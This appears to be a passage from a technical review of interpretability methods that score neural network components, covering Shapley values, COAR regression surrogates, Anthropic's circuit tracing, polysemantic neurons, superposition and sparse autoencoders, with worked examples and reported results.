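They grouped the network's 1,987 filters by the similarity of their maps and removed whole groups. Removing one group turned brown hair blond, and removing another turned blond hair brown. Without the group associated with teeth, a face smiled with its mouth closed. When the group for eyes was also removed, a dark shape appeared where the eyes should have been. The changed images show what the missing filters affected, which is more informative than a fall in accuracy.

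Dixit and colleagues list two limits besides the computation MSA requires. MSA can analyse interactions between pairs of units, but the paper doesn't report any, so we can't tell from its scores whether two experts do the same job. The scores also measure only how much a unit contributes, not how it does so.

### Attention heads, experts and layers

Most recent work on language models computes Shapley values for components larger than neurons. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) scores attention heads on pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, then groups grammatical phenomena that rely on similar heads.

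*CoKV* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores the attention heads of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to save memory. A language model stores information about earlier tokens for its attention heads, and the memory this takes grows with the length of the text. In the paper's game, an "absent" head still works but can use only the most recent tokens. The value function is the model's accuracy on a task.

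To save runs, Sun and colleagues compare each set of heads S with its complement, all the other heads. This works because a Shapley value is also an average of the differences v(S) − v(complement of S) over sets that contain the player. In the two-neuron chain, the differences for neuron 1 are 0 − 0 for the set {1} and 1 − 0 for the full set, which average ½ as before. Each comparison updates the scores of every head in S, whereas an ordinary marginal contribution updates only one head's score. This was still too slow, so they used only a few set sizes, which makes the result an approximation.

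The method then gave more memory to the heads with higher scores. Llama kept 97.29% of its performance with an average of 1.6% of the full store. The scores are evidently useful for allocating memory, but a head that needs only recent tokens would get a low score in this game even if it were essential.

Other studies use even fewer players:

- *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides the contribution of one attention head among its three inputs, called the query, key and value. An absent input comes from a corrupted prompt. Three players make only eight sets, so an exact calculation is easy.
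- *All for 1-Bit* (2026) treats whole layers as players when deciding how much to compress each one. An absent layer is a compressed one. The argument for using Shapley values is similar to Ghorbani and Zou's: compressing one layer changes what later layers receive, and they may amplify or compensate for the error.

Some methods use Shapley's name or formula but don't measure what happens when a component is missing from the model. *SHAPE* (2026) scores experts by how often the router uses them together. This avoids extra runs of the model, and the paper states that the scores aren't meant to be exact Shapley values. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) calculates scores for attention heads from the entropy of their attention patterns and leaves out interactions among three or more heads. Either score may help choose which components to prune, but testing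 that choice requires running the pruned model.

*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) scores attention heads and then individual neurons within the top 10% of heads. The value function is the performance of a probe, a separate classifier trained on the model's activations. A high score therefore means that a neuron's activations help the probe detect stereotypes, but the language model may not use that information when it generates text.

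Even with a well-chosen value function, a Shapley value is an average that can hide large differences. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) studied ten attention heads in GPT-2 as it completed sentences with the right name. Ten heads form only 1,024 sets, so they could test every set with mean ablation. For each head, they recorded how much it improved the logit difference when added to no other heads, to the set where it helped least, and to the set where it helped most.

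| Head | Added to no others | Least favourable set | Most favourable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | +0.15 | −1.21 | +0.19 |
| 10.0 | −0.24 | −0.25 | +0.78 |
| 8.6 | +0.47 | +0.32 | +1.82 |

The first number in a head's name is its layer. Head 10.0 seems slightly harmful when it is the only one of the ten present, but it helps considerably with the right partners. Head 9.6 helps a little by itself but is very harmful in some combinations. One average per head would hide this, and Aghilar and colleagues argue that a single interaction score for each pair of heads isn't enough either. Their alternative uses the extremes, which may come from sets that rarely matter in the working model, so it complements an average.

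### The cost of one ordering

Permutation sampling needs one measurement of v(S) for every player in every ordering. A complete ordering of Inception's 17,216 filters therefore takes 17,216 measurements. Ghorbani and Zou used 128 images for each, so one ordering would process 2.2 million images. Truncation after the first 10% of filters reduces this to about 220,000. They ran 3,000 orderings, most of which stopped before 1,500 filters, for a total of about 4.5 million measurements. (The paper prints 45 million, ten times the product of its own figures.)

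MSA on Mixtral used 1,000 orderings of 256 experts, which required 256,000 measurements. These took just under nine days on one A100 graphics processor, or about three seconds each.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model by current standards, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), or 458,752 in total. At three seconds per measurement, going through all of them in a single ordering would take 16 days, and 1,000 orderings would take more than 40 years. Truncation and more hardware would shorten this, but larger models have many more neurons.

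Precision is also a problem. If an accuracy of 70% were divided among this model's neurons, the average share would be 0.00015 percentage points. On a test with 128 questions, the smallest possible change in accuracy is 0.78 points, so most measurements would show no change. A continuous measure, such as the log probability of the right answer, avoids these jumps, but the average effects to be detected are still tiny.

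This is why researchers prefer to score heads, experts or small groups of neurons. Mixing different kinds of players causes another problem. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026), which searches for important components without Shapley values, counts 384 attention heads and 24,576 MLP neurons in GPT-2 Medium. When they were all in one pool, the search selected neurons almost exclusively. Combining the neurons into about as many groups as there are heads solved this, but the search no longer scored single neurons.

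### What deletion tests prove

Deletion tests remove the highest-scoring units and measure how much performance falls, which shows whether the network depends on them. Removing 20 chosen filters ruins Inception's performance, while removing 20 random ones has no effect, so the ranking clearly identifies filters the network depends on. A stricter control would take the random filters from the same layers as the chosen ones, since many of the chosen filters were in early layers, where damage can spread through the rest of the network.

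If removing the neurons with the highest Shapley values makes a network's performance collapse, that isn't specific evidence for Shapley values, because other rankings can also find critical neurons. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) ranks a language model's neurons by their sensitivity to small changes in the input, then searches for a minimal set whose removal cripples the model.

A small drop in performance after removing a unit also doesn't prove that the unit was unused, since another may have compensated for it. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, which switches off random filters during training and so encourages redundancy. The network kept working after they removed the lowest-scoring filters, almost half of the total, but removing the 30 highest-scoring filters still destroyed its performance.

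Above all, deleting a unit doesn't show what it does. Both neurons in the two-neuron chain would pass a deletion test perfectly, although neuron 2 only relays neuron 1's signal. A filter could be equally critical whether it detects an object, carries a signal from earlier filters or keeps later layers within their normal range.

Researchers usually describe a filter's role by looking at the images that activate it. One of the critical filters for dumbbells responded to people with visible arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells often include someone lifting them. Deletion supports the claim that the network uses this filter to recognise dumbbells, but only a handful of images support the claim that the filter detects arms. A direct test would compare photographs of dumbbells with and without people. If the description is right, the filter should be less active when no arms are visible,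 and removing it should harm recognition less in those photographs.

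## Linear surrogates fitted to switched-off components

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) applies LIME's recipe to components inside a network instead of words or pixels. Its method, COAR (component attribution via regression), switches off random sets of components, records the output on one example each time, and fits a linear model to the results. Each run provides information about every component, because each is either on or off, whereas each new measurement in permutation sampling provides the contribution of only one component.

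### Component attribution

Let f(z, C′) be the model's output on example z after we ablate every component in the set C′. A component attribution is a constant b and a list of scores wᵢ that approximate this output by adding up the scores of the components that remain:

f(z, C′) ≈ b + Σ wᵢ, summed over the components not in C′

Each score is a prediction. Switching off component i should lower the output by wᵢ, whatever else is off.

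COAR finds the scores in four steps:

1. Pick a fixed fraction of the components at random, such as 5%.
2. Set their weights to zero, run the network on z and record the output.
3. Repeat this tens of thousands of times with new random sets.
4. Choose b and the scores that minimize the sum of squared differences between the predicted and recorded outputs.

For classifiers, the output is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. This margin is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong.

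In the toy classifier, a linear surrogate with scores of 2 and −3 and a constant of 0 gives the exact logit for "not good" whichever neurons are switched off, but a deep network has no such exact surrogate.

| | LIME | COAR |
|---|---|---|
| What is switched off | words or image regions | filters or rows of weights |
| How | deleting the word, or filling in the region | setting the weights to zero |
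| How many at once | varies from copy to copy | always the same fraction |
| Weight of each run | higher for copies close to the original | equal |
| Which parts get a score | at most K | all of them |
| Number of runs | 5,000 by default for text | 50,000 to 200,000 |
| Main test | whether it finds words known to matter | whether it predicts new ablations |

COAR switches off a fixed fraction of components in each run, so its runs are all about equally close to the intact network. This serves much the same purpose as the proximity kernel in LIME, which COAR does not have. LIME needs the kernel to give more weight to the more complete of its altered copies, because they range from nearly complete to nearly empty. Shah and colleagues chose COAR's fraction by checking how much ablation harmed the networks. Ablating 15% of the components at random significantly lowered the accuracy of two image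 networks, but not of a third. The choice of fraction affects the scores, as kernel width does in LIME. Scores from runs with 5% of the components off were better at predicting the effects of small ablations, and scores from runs with 10% off were better for large ones.

When every run switches off the same fraction of components, the regression determines the differences between scores but not their overall level. Suppose a network has three components, and each run switches off exactly one. The output is 4 without A, 6 without B and 7 without C. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 with a constant of 3 fit these results perfectly, but so do scores of 4, 2 and 1 with a constant of 1. Two components are present in every run, so adding 1 to every score and subtracting 2 from the constant changes none of the predictions. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that a component is useless. Running the intact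 network would determine the level, because the first solution predicts an output of 7 and the second predicts 8.

In a large network, the difference between COAR's scores for two components approaches the difference between their average effects as the number of runs grows. LIME's weights for image regions also approach average effects when the kernel is very wide. However, LIME averages over all combinations of regions, while COAR averages only over networks with 5% or 10% of their components switched off.

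### Predicting new ablations

A surrogate can fit the runs it was trained on and still be wrong about others. Shah and colleagues therefore drew new random sets of components, used the scores to predict the output for each set, and ran the network with those components switched off. For each example, they calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, then averaged the correlations over many examples.

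The three main experiments used image classifiers. One was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and the other two were a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Other experiments used two language models, GPT-2 on short stories and Phi-2 on yes-or-no questions.

| Network | Components | Fraction ablated | Runs | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
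| ResNet-18 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| Vision transformer | 82,944 rows of weights | 5% | 200,000 | shown only in a plot |
| GPT-2 | 64,512 weight vectors | 2.5% | 200,000 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2 | 55,552 blocks of ten weight vectors | 2.5% | 100,000 | 0.66 |

These correlations are high for such a simple model of a deep network, but they leave a lot unexplained. A correlation of 0.65 means the linear model accounts for about 42% of the variation in the output, and 0.74 means about 55%. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the predictions have the right scale or level, so doubling every predicted change would leave the correlation the same.

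Shah and colleagues compared COAR with four other scores:

- leave-one-out, the loss from ablating each component alone
- a gradient estimate of that loss, similar to attribution patching
- conductance
- internal influence

COAR did better than all four other methods on each image network. On the ResNet-50, leave-one-out was second best, with a correlation of 0.34. Conductance and internal influence had low correlations on all three networks.

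As in Ghorbani and Zou's comparison with conductance, the test suits the method that learns from ablating many components at once. The comparison with leave-one-out is more informative, because people often use single ablations to guess the effect of larger ones. COAR still beat leave-one-out with a fifth of its usual runs. For the ResNet-50, that was 20,000 runs, fewer than the 22,720 leave-one-out needs, so extra computation doesn't fully explain COAR's advantage.

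### Where a linear fit should fail

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model has no obvious reason to work, since components interact in highly nonlinear ways. One likely explanation is that COAR only has to describe networks close to the intact one. Each run of the ResNet-50 switches off about 1,100 filters at once, so the change in output is the sum of many effects, and no single interaction affects it much.

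The two-unit networks from the discussion of ablation show what this can hide. One outputs 1 if either unit is on, and the other outputs 1 only if both are on. Suppose each unit is off in 10% of runs, independently of the other.

| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score of each unit | 0 | 1 |
| COAR score of each unit | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Loss from ablating both, predicted by COAR | 0.2 | 1.8 |
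| Actual loss from ablating both | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation of COAR's predictions with the output | 0.43 | 0.97 |

COAR's score for each unit is close to its leave-one-out score because the other unit is present in 90% of runs. Runs with both units off are rare, so the linear fit is good when both units are needed. The fit is poor when either unit is enough, because the output then changes only in those runs.

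Poor predictions about redundant units hardly affect the average correlation, because both units are off in only 1% of runs, and those runs cause little of the variation that COAR has to predict. The correlation can therefore be high even when COAR is badly wrong about backup components. To find out what happens when a component and all its backups are gone, it is better to run that ablation directly.

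As expected, the fit also gets worse as the ablations get larger. For the ResNet-18, the correlation fell from 0.74 when 10% of the filters were switched off to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. Shah and colleagues take this decline as a sign that linear scores may be too simple, and suggest trying decision trees or other nonlinear surrogates.

### Ablation is not removal

Shah and colleagues point out that setting a component's weights to zero doesn't remove it from the network. The later layers still receive a number from it, and the ablation may push their activations into a range they rarely reach in normal use. A neuron with zero weights can still output a nonzero value if the constant added to its weighted sum remains. COAR predicts how the network responds to this ablation, not how it would have worked if it had been trained without the component.

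To see how much the kind of ablation matters, they halved the activations of the chosen filters in the ResNet-18 instead of zeroing their weights. The new scores were similar to the old ones and could predict the effects of zeroing. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because both methods shrink a filter's signal. Replacing a filter's activation with its average, or with its value on another image, might give different scores.

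### Using the scores to edit a network

Attributions that predict the effects of ablations can also help choose which components to ablate. Shah and colleagues' method, COAR-EDIT, uses them to edit a model without retraining. It takes a few target examples whose outputs should change and a few reference examples whose outputs should stay the same. It compares each component's average score on the two groups, divides the difference by its standard error (as in a t-test), ranks the components by the result, and ablates those at one end of the ranking.

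| Goal | Components ablated | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 | 66% | 20% |
| Recognize water birds on land backgrounds | 210 | 64% | 83% |
| Recognize blond men as blond | 26 | 47% | 85% |
| Ignore a planted trigger | 25 | 37% | 84% |
| Ignore misleading text in photographs | 300 | 54% | 86% |

The planted trigger was a blue square that Shah and colleagues added to half the aeroplane pictures in the training data, so the network tended to call any picture with the square an aeroplane. For the misleading text, they chose the components using synthetic labels and tested the edit on real ones, such as the word "taxi" next to a household object. Most edits had little effect on other images, but the edit for blond men lowered overall accuracy by about 5%.

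They could also correct single mistakes. Ablating three filters changed one prediction from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen". When they corrected each error in the ImageNet validation set separately, overall accuracy fell by a median of at most 0.2%.

The edits are useful evidence because they test the scores on deliberately chosen sets of components, which random ablations almost never include. They also show that the scores reflect differences between kinds of image. But the main comparison is with the unedited network, so we can't tell whether a ranking that takes less computation would have found equally good edits. Shah and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether locating a behaviour helps to edit it, and cite a study of factual knowledge in language models where it didn't help.

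The scores show which images depend on a filter, but not always what the filter does. When Shah and colleagues looked at the highest-scoring images for individual filters, some filters had an obvious theme, such as watch faces or purple flowers. For others, the images had little in common.

### The local replacement model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, deals with this problem by using learned features, which are patterns of activation that tend to have a clearer meaning than single neurons. It also produces a linear model of a network's internals for a single example, but without fitting a regression to ablations.

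Researchers first train a separate network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the outputs of a language model's MLPs using learned features. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives only a rough copy of the original model. For an 18-layer research model, the best copy predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts.

For a given prompt, two changes turn this copy into a local replacement model:

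- **Freezing.** The attention patterns, which determine how much information each token receives from earlier ones, keep the values they had in the original model's run. So do the factors that rescale the residual stream.
- **Error terms.** At each layer and token, the model adds the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's imitation of it.

With these changes, the local replacement model has exactly the same logits as the original. The influence of one feature on another is now linear, apart from a threshold that each feature must pass to become active. The direct effect of feature s on a later feature t is

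(activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

and the effects from all sources add up to the sum that t compares with its threshold. Suppose one feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5, another has an activation of 1 and a weight of −1, and the error terms contribute 0.4. The sum is 3 − 1 + 0.4 = 2.4. If the threshold is 1, halving the first feature's activation would lower the sum to 0.9 and switch t off. Since the sum is linear, SHAP with a baseline of 0 would assign the same 3, −1 and 0.4. A graph of these effects traces a prediction back to the words of the prompt.

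In COAR, as in any regression, the error is the difference between the predicted and actual outputs, so a large error indicates a poor surrogate. The local replacement model instead includes error terms as constants that make it match the original model exactly, so the match is no evidence that the replacement model is right. If an earlier feature changes, the original MLP's output may change in ways that the transcoder doesn't capture, but the error term stays the same. The graph also can't trace an error term back any further. For one disguised request to write malware, almost everything in the graph at the disguised words was error.

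Unlike COAR, which is fitted to the results of interventions, the local replacement model has to be tested on them afterwards. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features in the original model. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted by the graphs. They also made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model, and compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be the same direction), but the match became much worse over several layers.

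These tests are easier to pass than they seem, because Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention patterns in the original model too. They explain that this almost guarantees an intervention will confirm a direct effect between two features, so the more informative test is whether the graph predicts the indirect effects.

Freezing attention also removes part of what needs explaining. For a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. COAR avoids this gap because attention can change with each ablation, but its scores don't show the path by which a component affects the output.

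The software library *circuit-tracer* computes such graphs for language models that have trained transcoders, and lets users test the graphs by changing feature values. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) also describes a network's internal connections with a single linear graph. To test the graph's scores, it blocked one component's output from reaching later attention heads or later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Among components in the same layer of Pythia-6.9B, a language model, the rank correlation between the score and the drop in performance was 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLPs. The effects were averaged over ordinary text, so these results don't show that the graph explains a particular prediction.

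### Cheaper surrogates and interactions

COAR's main practical problem is the number of runs it needs. *ContextCite* (2024), which scores the passages in a language model's prompt, needs far fewer because it assumes that only a handful of passages matter and fits the surrogate with Lasso. That assumption is less safe for a network's components, since thousands of them may each contribute a little. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also scores parts of the prompt, but avoids fitting a new regression for each example. It trains one function to compute scores from the model's attention, so that the scores predict the effects of ablations.

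*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns scores that rank internal components by importance, without trying to predict the output of every ablated network. At each training step, the method picks a random number k, keeps roughly the top k components in the current order, and gives the others their activations from a paired prompt. It then adjusts the scores to bring the output closer to the original answer. Since k varies, the same order has to work for small and large sets. This optimizes the scores directly for finding a good circuit, but they don't estimate how much the output would change without each component.

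None of these scores has a separate term for a pair of components. In the two-unit networks above, adding a term for the interaction between the units would make the fit exact. Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, build a surrogate that can capture such interactions for networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. For each jet, they make 50,000 small random changes to the particles' measurements and fit a small network that learns a curve for each connection. Its derivatives measure how strongly each pair or triplet of particles interacts.

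On 10,000 new changes per jet, the surrogate typically explained about 99% of the variation in the output of an eight-block Particle Transformer, a network designed for jets. For a standard transformer of the same depth, the figure was 85% to 88%. These figures are much higher than COAR's, but the task is easier, with at most 32 particles and only small changes. Despite the title, the parts that Laatu and colleagues change are also inputs rather than components of the network.

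Fitting the same kind of surrogate to a network's components would be much harder. The ResNet-50's 22,720 filters form about 258 million pairs. If each run switches off 5% of the filters, a given filter is off in about 5,000 of 100,000 runs, but a given pair is off together in only about 250. A surrogate with interactions is therefore more practical for a few dozen attention heads, or for a short list of filters chosen by a linear fit. But a linear fit can score redundant filters close to zero, so the list may leave out the pairs that need an interaction term.

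## Whether a neuron is the right thing to score

A list of neuron scores can be correct and still explain very little. The usual argument against neuron attributions goes like this:

1. An attribution explains a prediction only if its reader knows what each scored unit stands for. LIME met this condition by scoring words and image regions instead of embeddings.
2. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and many learned features involve several neurons.
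3. A list of neuron scores therefore doesn't explain a prediction.

In the toy classifier, the negation neuron's score of −3 is informative because we know that the neuron detects "not" together with "good". If it also responded to mentions of popcorn, we couldn't tell from the score alone which of the two had activated it.

### Polysemantic neurons

A neuron that responds to several unrelated kinds of input is called polysemantic. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites examples from the second-to-last layer of the image network ResNet-50. One neuron was highly active on images of lipstick and wild boars. Another responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground, and a third to hedge mazes and small terriers.

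In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) trained simple classifiers on the activations of VGG-19 to detect concepts, and used Shapley values to score each neuron's contribution to each concept. The classifiers for "bird" and "car" relied on some of the same neurons, so the bird classifier also responded to the wheels of cars.

A neuron can have several uses without being polysemantic. In the same network, one neuron contributed to the nested categories "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal", "carnivore" and "canine". *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to both cats and dogs. That unit has one meaning if the categories are as broad as "mammal", but two if they are species.

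Some measurements probably exaggerate the problem. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) listed the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that were most active on each class of text in a dataset. The lists for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, compared with the 30% expected by chance. But a neuron that responds only to talk about films would be on both lists.

Ambiguous words are another source of error. A neuron that detects the word "bank" activates on text about rivers and text about money, and a standard test may count those as two concepts. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word form. All the inputs contained ambiguous words, so the figure for ordinary text is probably lower.

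A direct comparison still favours learned features over neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, compared 100 random neurons with 100 random learned features. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each unit and used it to predict the unit's activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the learned features. Researchers also inspected 50 of each by hand and found the neurons harder to interpret.

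### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activation. Two neurons can represent three features, for example, if their activations can be negative:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

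To detect a feature, a later layer can multiply the two activations by the numbers in that feature's row, add the results and apply a ReLU. If only A is present, this gives 1 for A and 0 for B and C. If A and B are both present, it gives 0.5 for each. If all three are present, the activations cancel and the layer detects none of them. Superposition therefore works only if the features rarely occur together.

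Both halves of the argument's second step follow, because neuron 1 responds to all three features, and features B and C each need both neurons. In real language models, a feature can combine many more neurons. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* describes interpretable features as typically combinations of "extremely many neurons".

The evidence for superposition is mostly indirect, and Sharkey and colleagues consider it unclear whether the hypothesis is fundamentally true or merely useful. Polysemantic neurons can also have other causes. According to work cited in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, random initial weights can produce them even in a network with enough neurons for all its features.

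### The choice of axes

If a feature is a pattern across several neurons, we could score patterns instead of neurons, but the scores then depend on which patterns we choose. Suppose the rest of the network computes

g = a₁ + a₂

and both activations are 1. With a baseline of 0, each neuron gets a score of 1. The same state can also be described along two other axes:

u = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and v = (a₁ − a₂)/√2

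Now u = √2, v = 0 and g = √2 · u, so u gets a score of √2 · √2 = 2 and v gets 0. Turning the axes by other angles gives other divisions:

| Rotation of the axes | First unit | Second unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (the neurons) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 15° | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 45° (u and v) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

SHAP, integrated gradients and ablation all give these numbers, because g is linear. The total is always 2, but the split depends entirely on the units.

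*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* treats polysemantic neurons as a consequence of this freedom to change axes. But the freedom is limited inside an MLP because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. If we rotate the toy classifier's two neurons, we get units that no ReLU acts on. Arora and colleagues call axes that the architecture favours a privileged basis. An MLP's output, which is the activations multiplied by the output weights, has no such axes.

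To test whether this difference matters, Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients to find the circuit in Llama 3.1 8B that chooses between singular and plural verbs. The circuit had to be about 100 times as large when its units were the entries of the MLPs' outputs as when they were neurons. Many earlier comparisons had treated these output entries as the neurons, which made neurons look worse than they are.

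### Using scores without understanding the units

A reader must know what each unit stands for when attributions are used as an explanation, but attributions have other uses. Ghorbani and Zou improved a face classifier by removing its most harmful filters, without needing to know what the filters detected.

*ADAG* gives a similar example for language models. It studied a prompt about leftover pills that made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give harmful medical advice in 28% of runs. It traced the important neurons for about 150 variants of the prompt, sorted them into 20 clusters with similar attributions, and had a language model label each cluster. It then switched each cluster off or doubled its activations, and counted harmful answers in 50 runs.

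| Automatic label | Neurons | Correlation of the cluster's score with harmful answers | Harmful answers, cluster off | Harmful answers, cluster doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 13 | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| medication safety deflection | 23 | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |

A developer looking for neurons that affect the harmful answers can use the first two rows without reading the labels. In the third row, switching the cluster off eliminated the harmful advice, even though its label and negative correlation both suggest that it steers the model towards safe answers.

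### Labelling neurons

A polysemantic neuron can also have a clear role in a single prediction. If a neuron responds to both lipstick and wild boars, a LIME or SHAP explanation of its activation on a photograph shows which of them activated it. The explanation covers only that photograph, so the neuron doesn't need to have a single meaning across all inputs.

*ADAG* combines the two kinds of score. It scores each word of the prompt for its effect on a neuron, and each neuron for its effect on the model's most likely next tokens. A language model turns each set of scores into a description. A second language model predicts the scores from the description alone, and the correlation between predicted and actual scores measures how good the description is.

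The developers compared these descriptions with a human expert's for eight groups of neurons that help Llama answer "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

| What the description covers | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Which words activate the neurons | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| How the neurons affect the output | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The language model had an advantage because the developers used the same score to pick the best of its 20 attempts. Still, the test shows that automatic descriptions can contain information about neurons.

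Labels based on the word where a neuron activates can miss what caused the activation. *ADAG* measured how much of the activation came from the eight preceding tokens, for 128 random neurons in each layer. Those tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers.

A label can also be accurate for strong activations and wrong for weaker ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested how easily a language model could recognise the text that activates a given unit. Neurons did about as well as learned features at their highest activations, but noticeably worse across the whole range. Researchers usually base labels on the strongest examples, but a neuron may be only moderately active in the prediction that needs explaining.

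### Circuits made of neurons

The strongest case for scoring neurons comes from Arora and colleagues, who compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of learned features. They used four types of sentence from a standard test of subject-verb agreement. For each type, they calculated attributions on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, then tested the circuits on 40 other pairs.

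A good circuit had to pass two tests. In the faithfulness test, which Mueller and colleagues also used, mean-ablating everything outside the circuit should preserve the model's preference for the correct verb. In the second test, which Arora and colleagues call completeness, ablating the circuit itself should remove that preference. A circuit that leaves out backup components can pass the first test but fails the second.

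With integrated gradients, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of learned features. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues used RelP instead, and their circuit of about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. Learned features even had some advantage in the comparison, since their circuits could include an error term for whatever the features missed. Neurons were also competitive in two Gemma 2 models, though the task was the same.

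A small circuit can still be hard to understand. The neuron with the highest score at the subject of the sentence had separate automatic labels for its positive and negative sides. The positive label referred to the word "podem", a Portuguese verb form meaning "can", and the negative label to "direct references to objects or concepts". When Arora and colleagues read the examples themselves, they found that the negative side responded to plural subjects in English, such as "they", a clear role that the label had missed.

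Arora and colleagues also traced the circuit for the question about Dallas. They used the attributions to pick out 257 neurons, then selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations in five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states.

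One neuron from the "say a capital" group had a similar role across 50 questions of this kind. In most of them, changing its activation could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital. This is good evidence that a single neuron can have a meaningful role. But the 23 neurons are only 9% of those the method found, and Arora and colleagues chose them because they made sense. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

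They also removed 12 neurons by hand because these were active on every task. If the baseline had been average activations instead of 0, some of these neurons might have scored close to 0 and not needed manual removal.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The main alternative is to train a second network to find better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a list of activations x and calculates

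f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

where W, b and c are learned. The list f is usually much longer than x, and each entry is the activation of one learned feature. The autoencoder then multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's own list of numbers and adds up the results to reconstruct x. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with as few active features as possible.

In the superposition example, a successful SAE would have three features for the two neurons. If the neurons had activations of −0.5 and 0.87, only the feature for B would be active.

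A transcoder has the same structure, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it approximates a step of the computation. The local replacement model of Ameisen and colleagues uses a version that covers several layers.

Learned features can be players in a Shapley calculation. *MinShap* (2026) defines the value function as

v(S) = g(D(M_S E(h)))

Here h is the list of activations, E computes the learned features, M_S sets every feature outside S to zero, D reconstructs the activations, and g is the rest of the model. We rebuild the activations from only the features in S and run the rest of the model on them.

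The scores then explain the reconstruction, which may give a different output from the original model. Suppose a logit is 5 with the true activations, 4.2 with the full reconstruction and 1 when every feature is zero. The Shapley values add up to 3.2 instead of 4, and the missing 0.8 comes from what the SAE failed to capture. We could treat the reconstruction error as another player, but it would not be interpretable.

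An SAE's reconstruction errors can be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 reduced the model's performance to that of a model trained with only 10% as much computation. A larger SAE reduces the error, but an extremely large one would have a separate feature for every example it was trained on and would explain nothing.

Larger SAEs also tend to split features, so a feature for cats may become separate features for Siamese, Persian and other cats. Another problem is absorption, in which a feature for words beginning with "e" stops responding to "elephant" because "elephant" has its own feature. Splitting and absorption both change the set of players, which can change the Shapley scores.

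Learned features don't always separate multiple meanings, either. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* reports that 18% to 32% of the active features in each layer of SAEs trained on GPT-2 didn't distinguish between different senses of the same word. Making the SAE four times as large barely changed this.

### A test of SHAP on learned features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared SHAP scores for learned features with the effects of interventions. They trained probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews using feature activations from a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features in GPT-2 Small, and used SHAP to explain the probes' predictions. Then they changed each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

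| Score, averaged over reviews | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, probe with a hidden layer | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |

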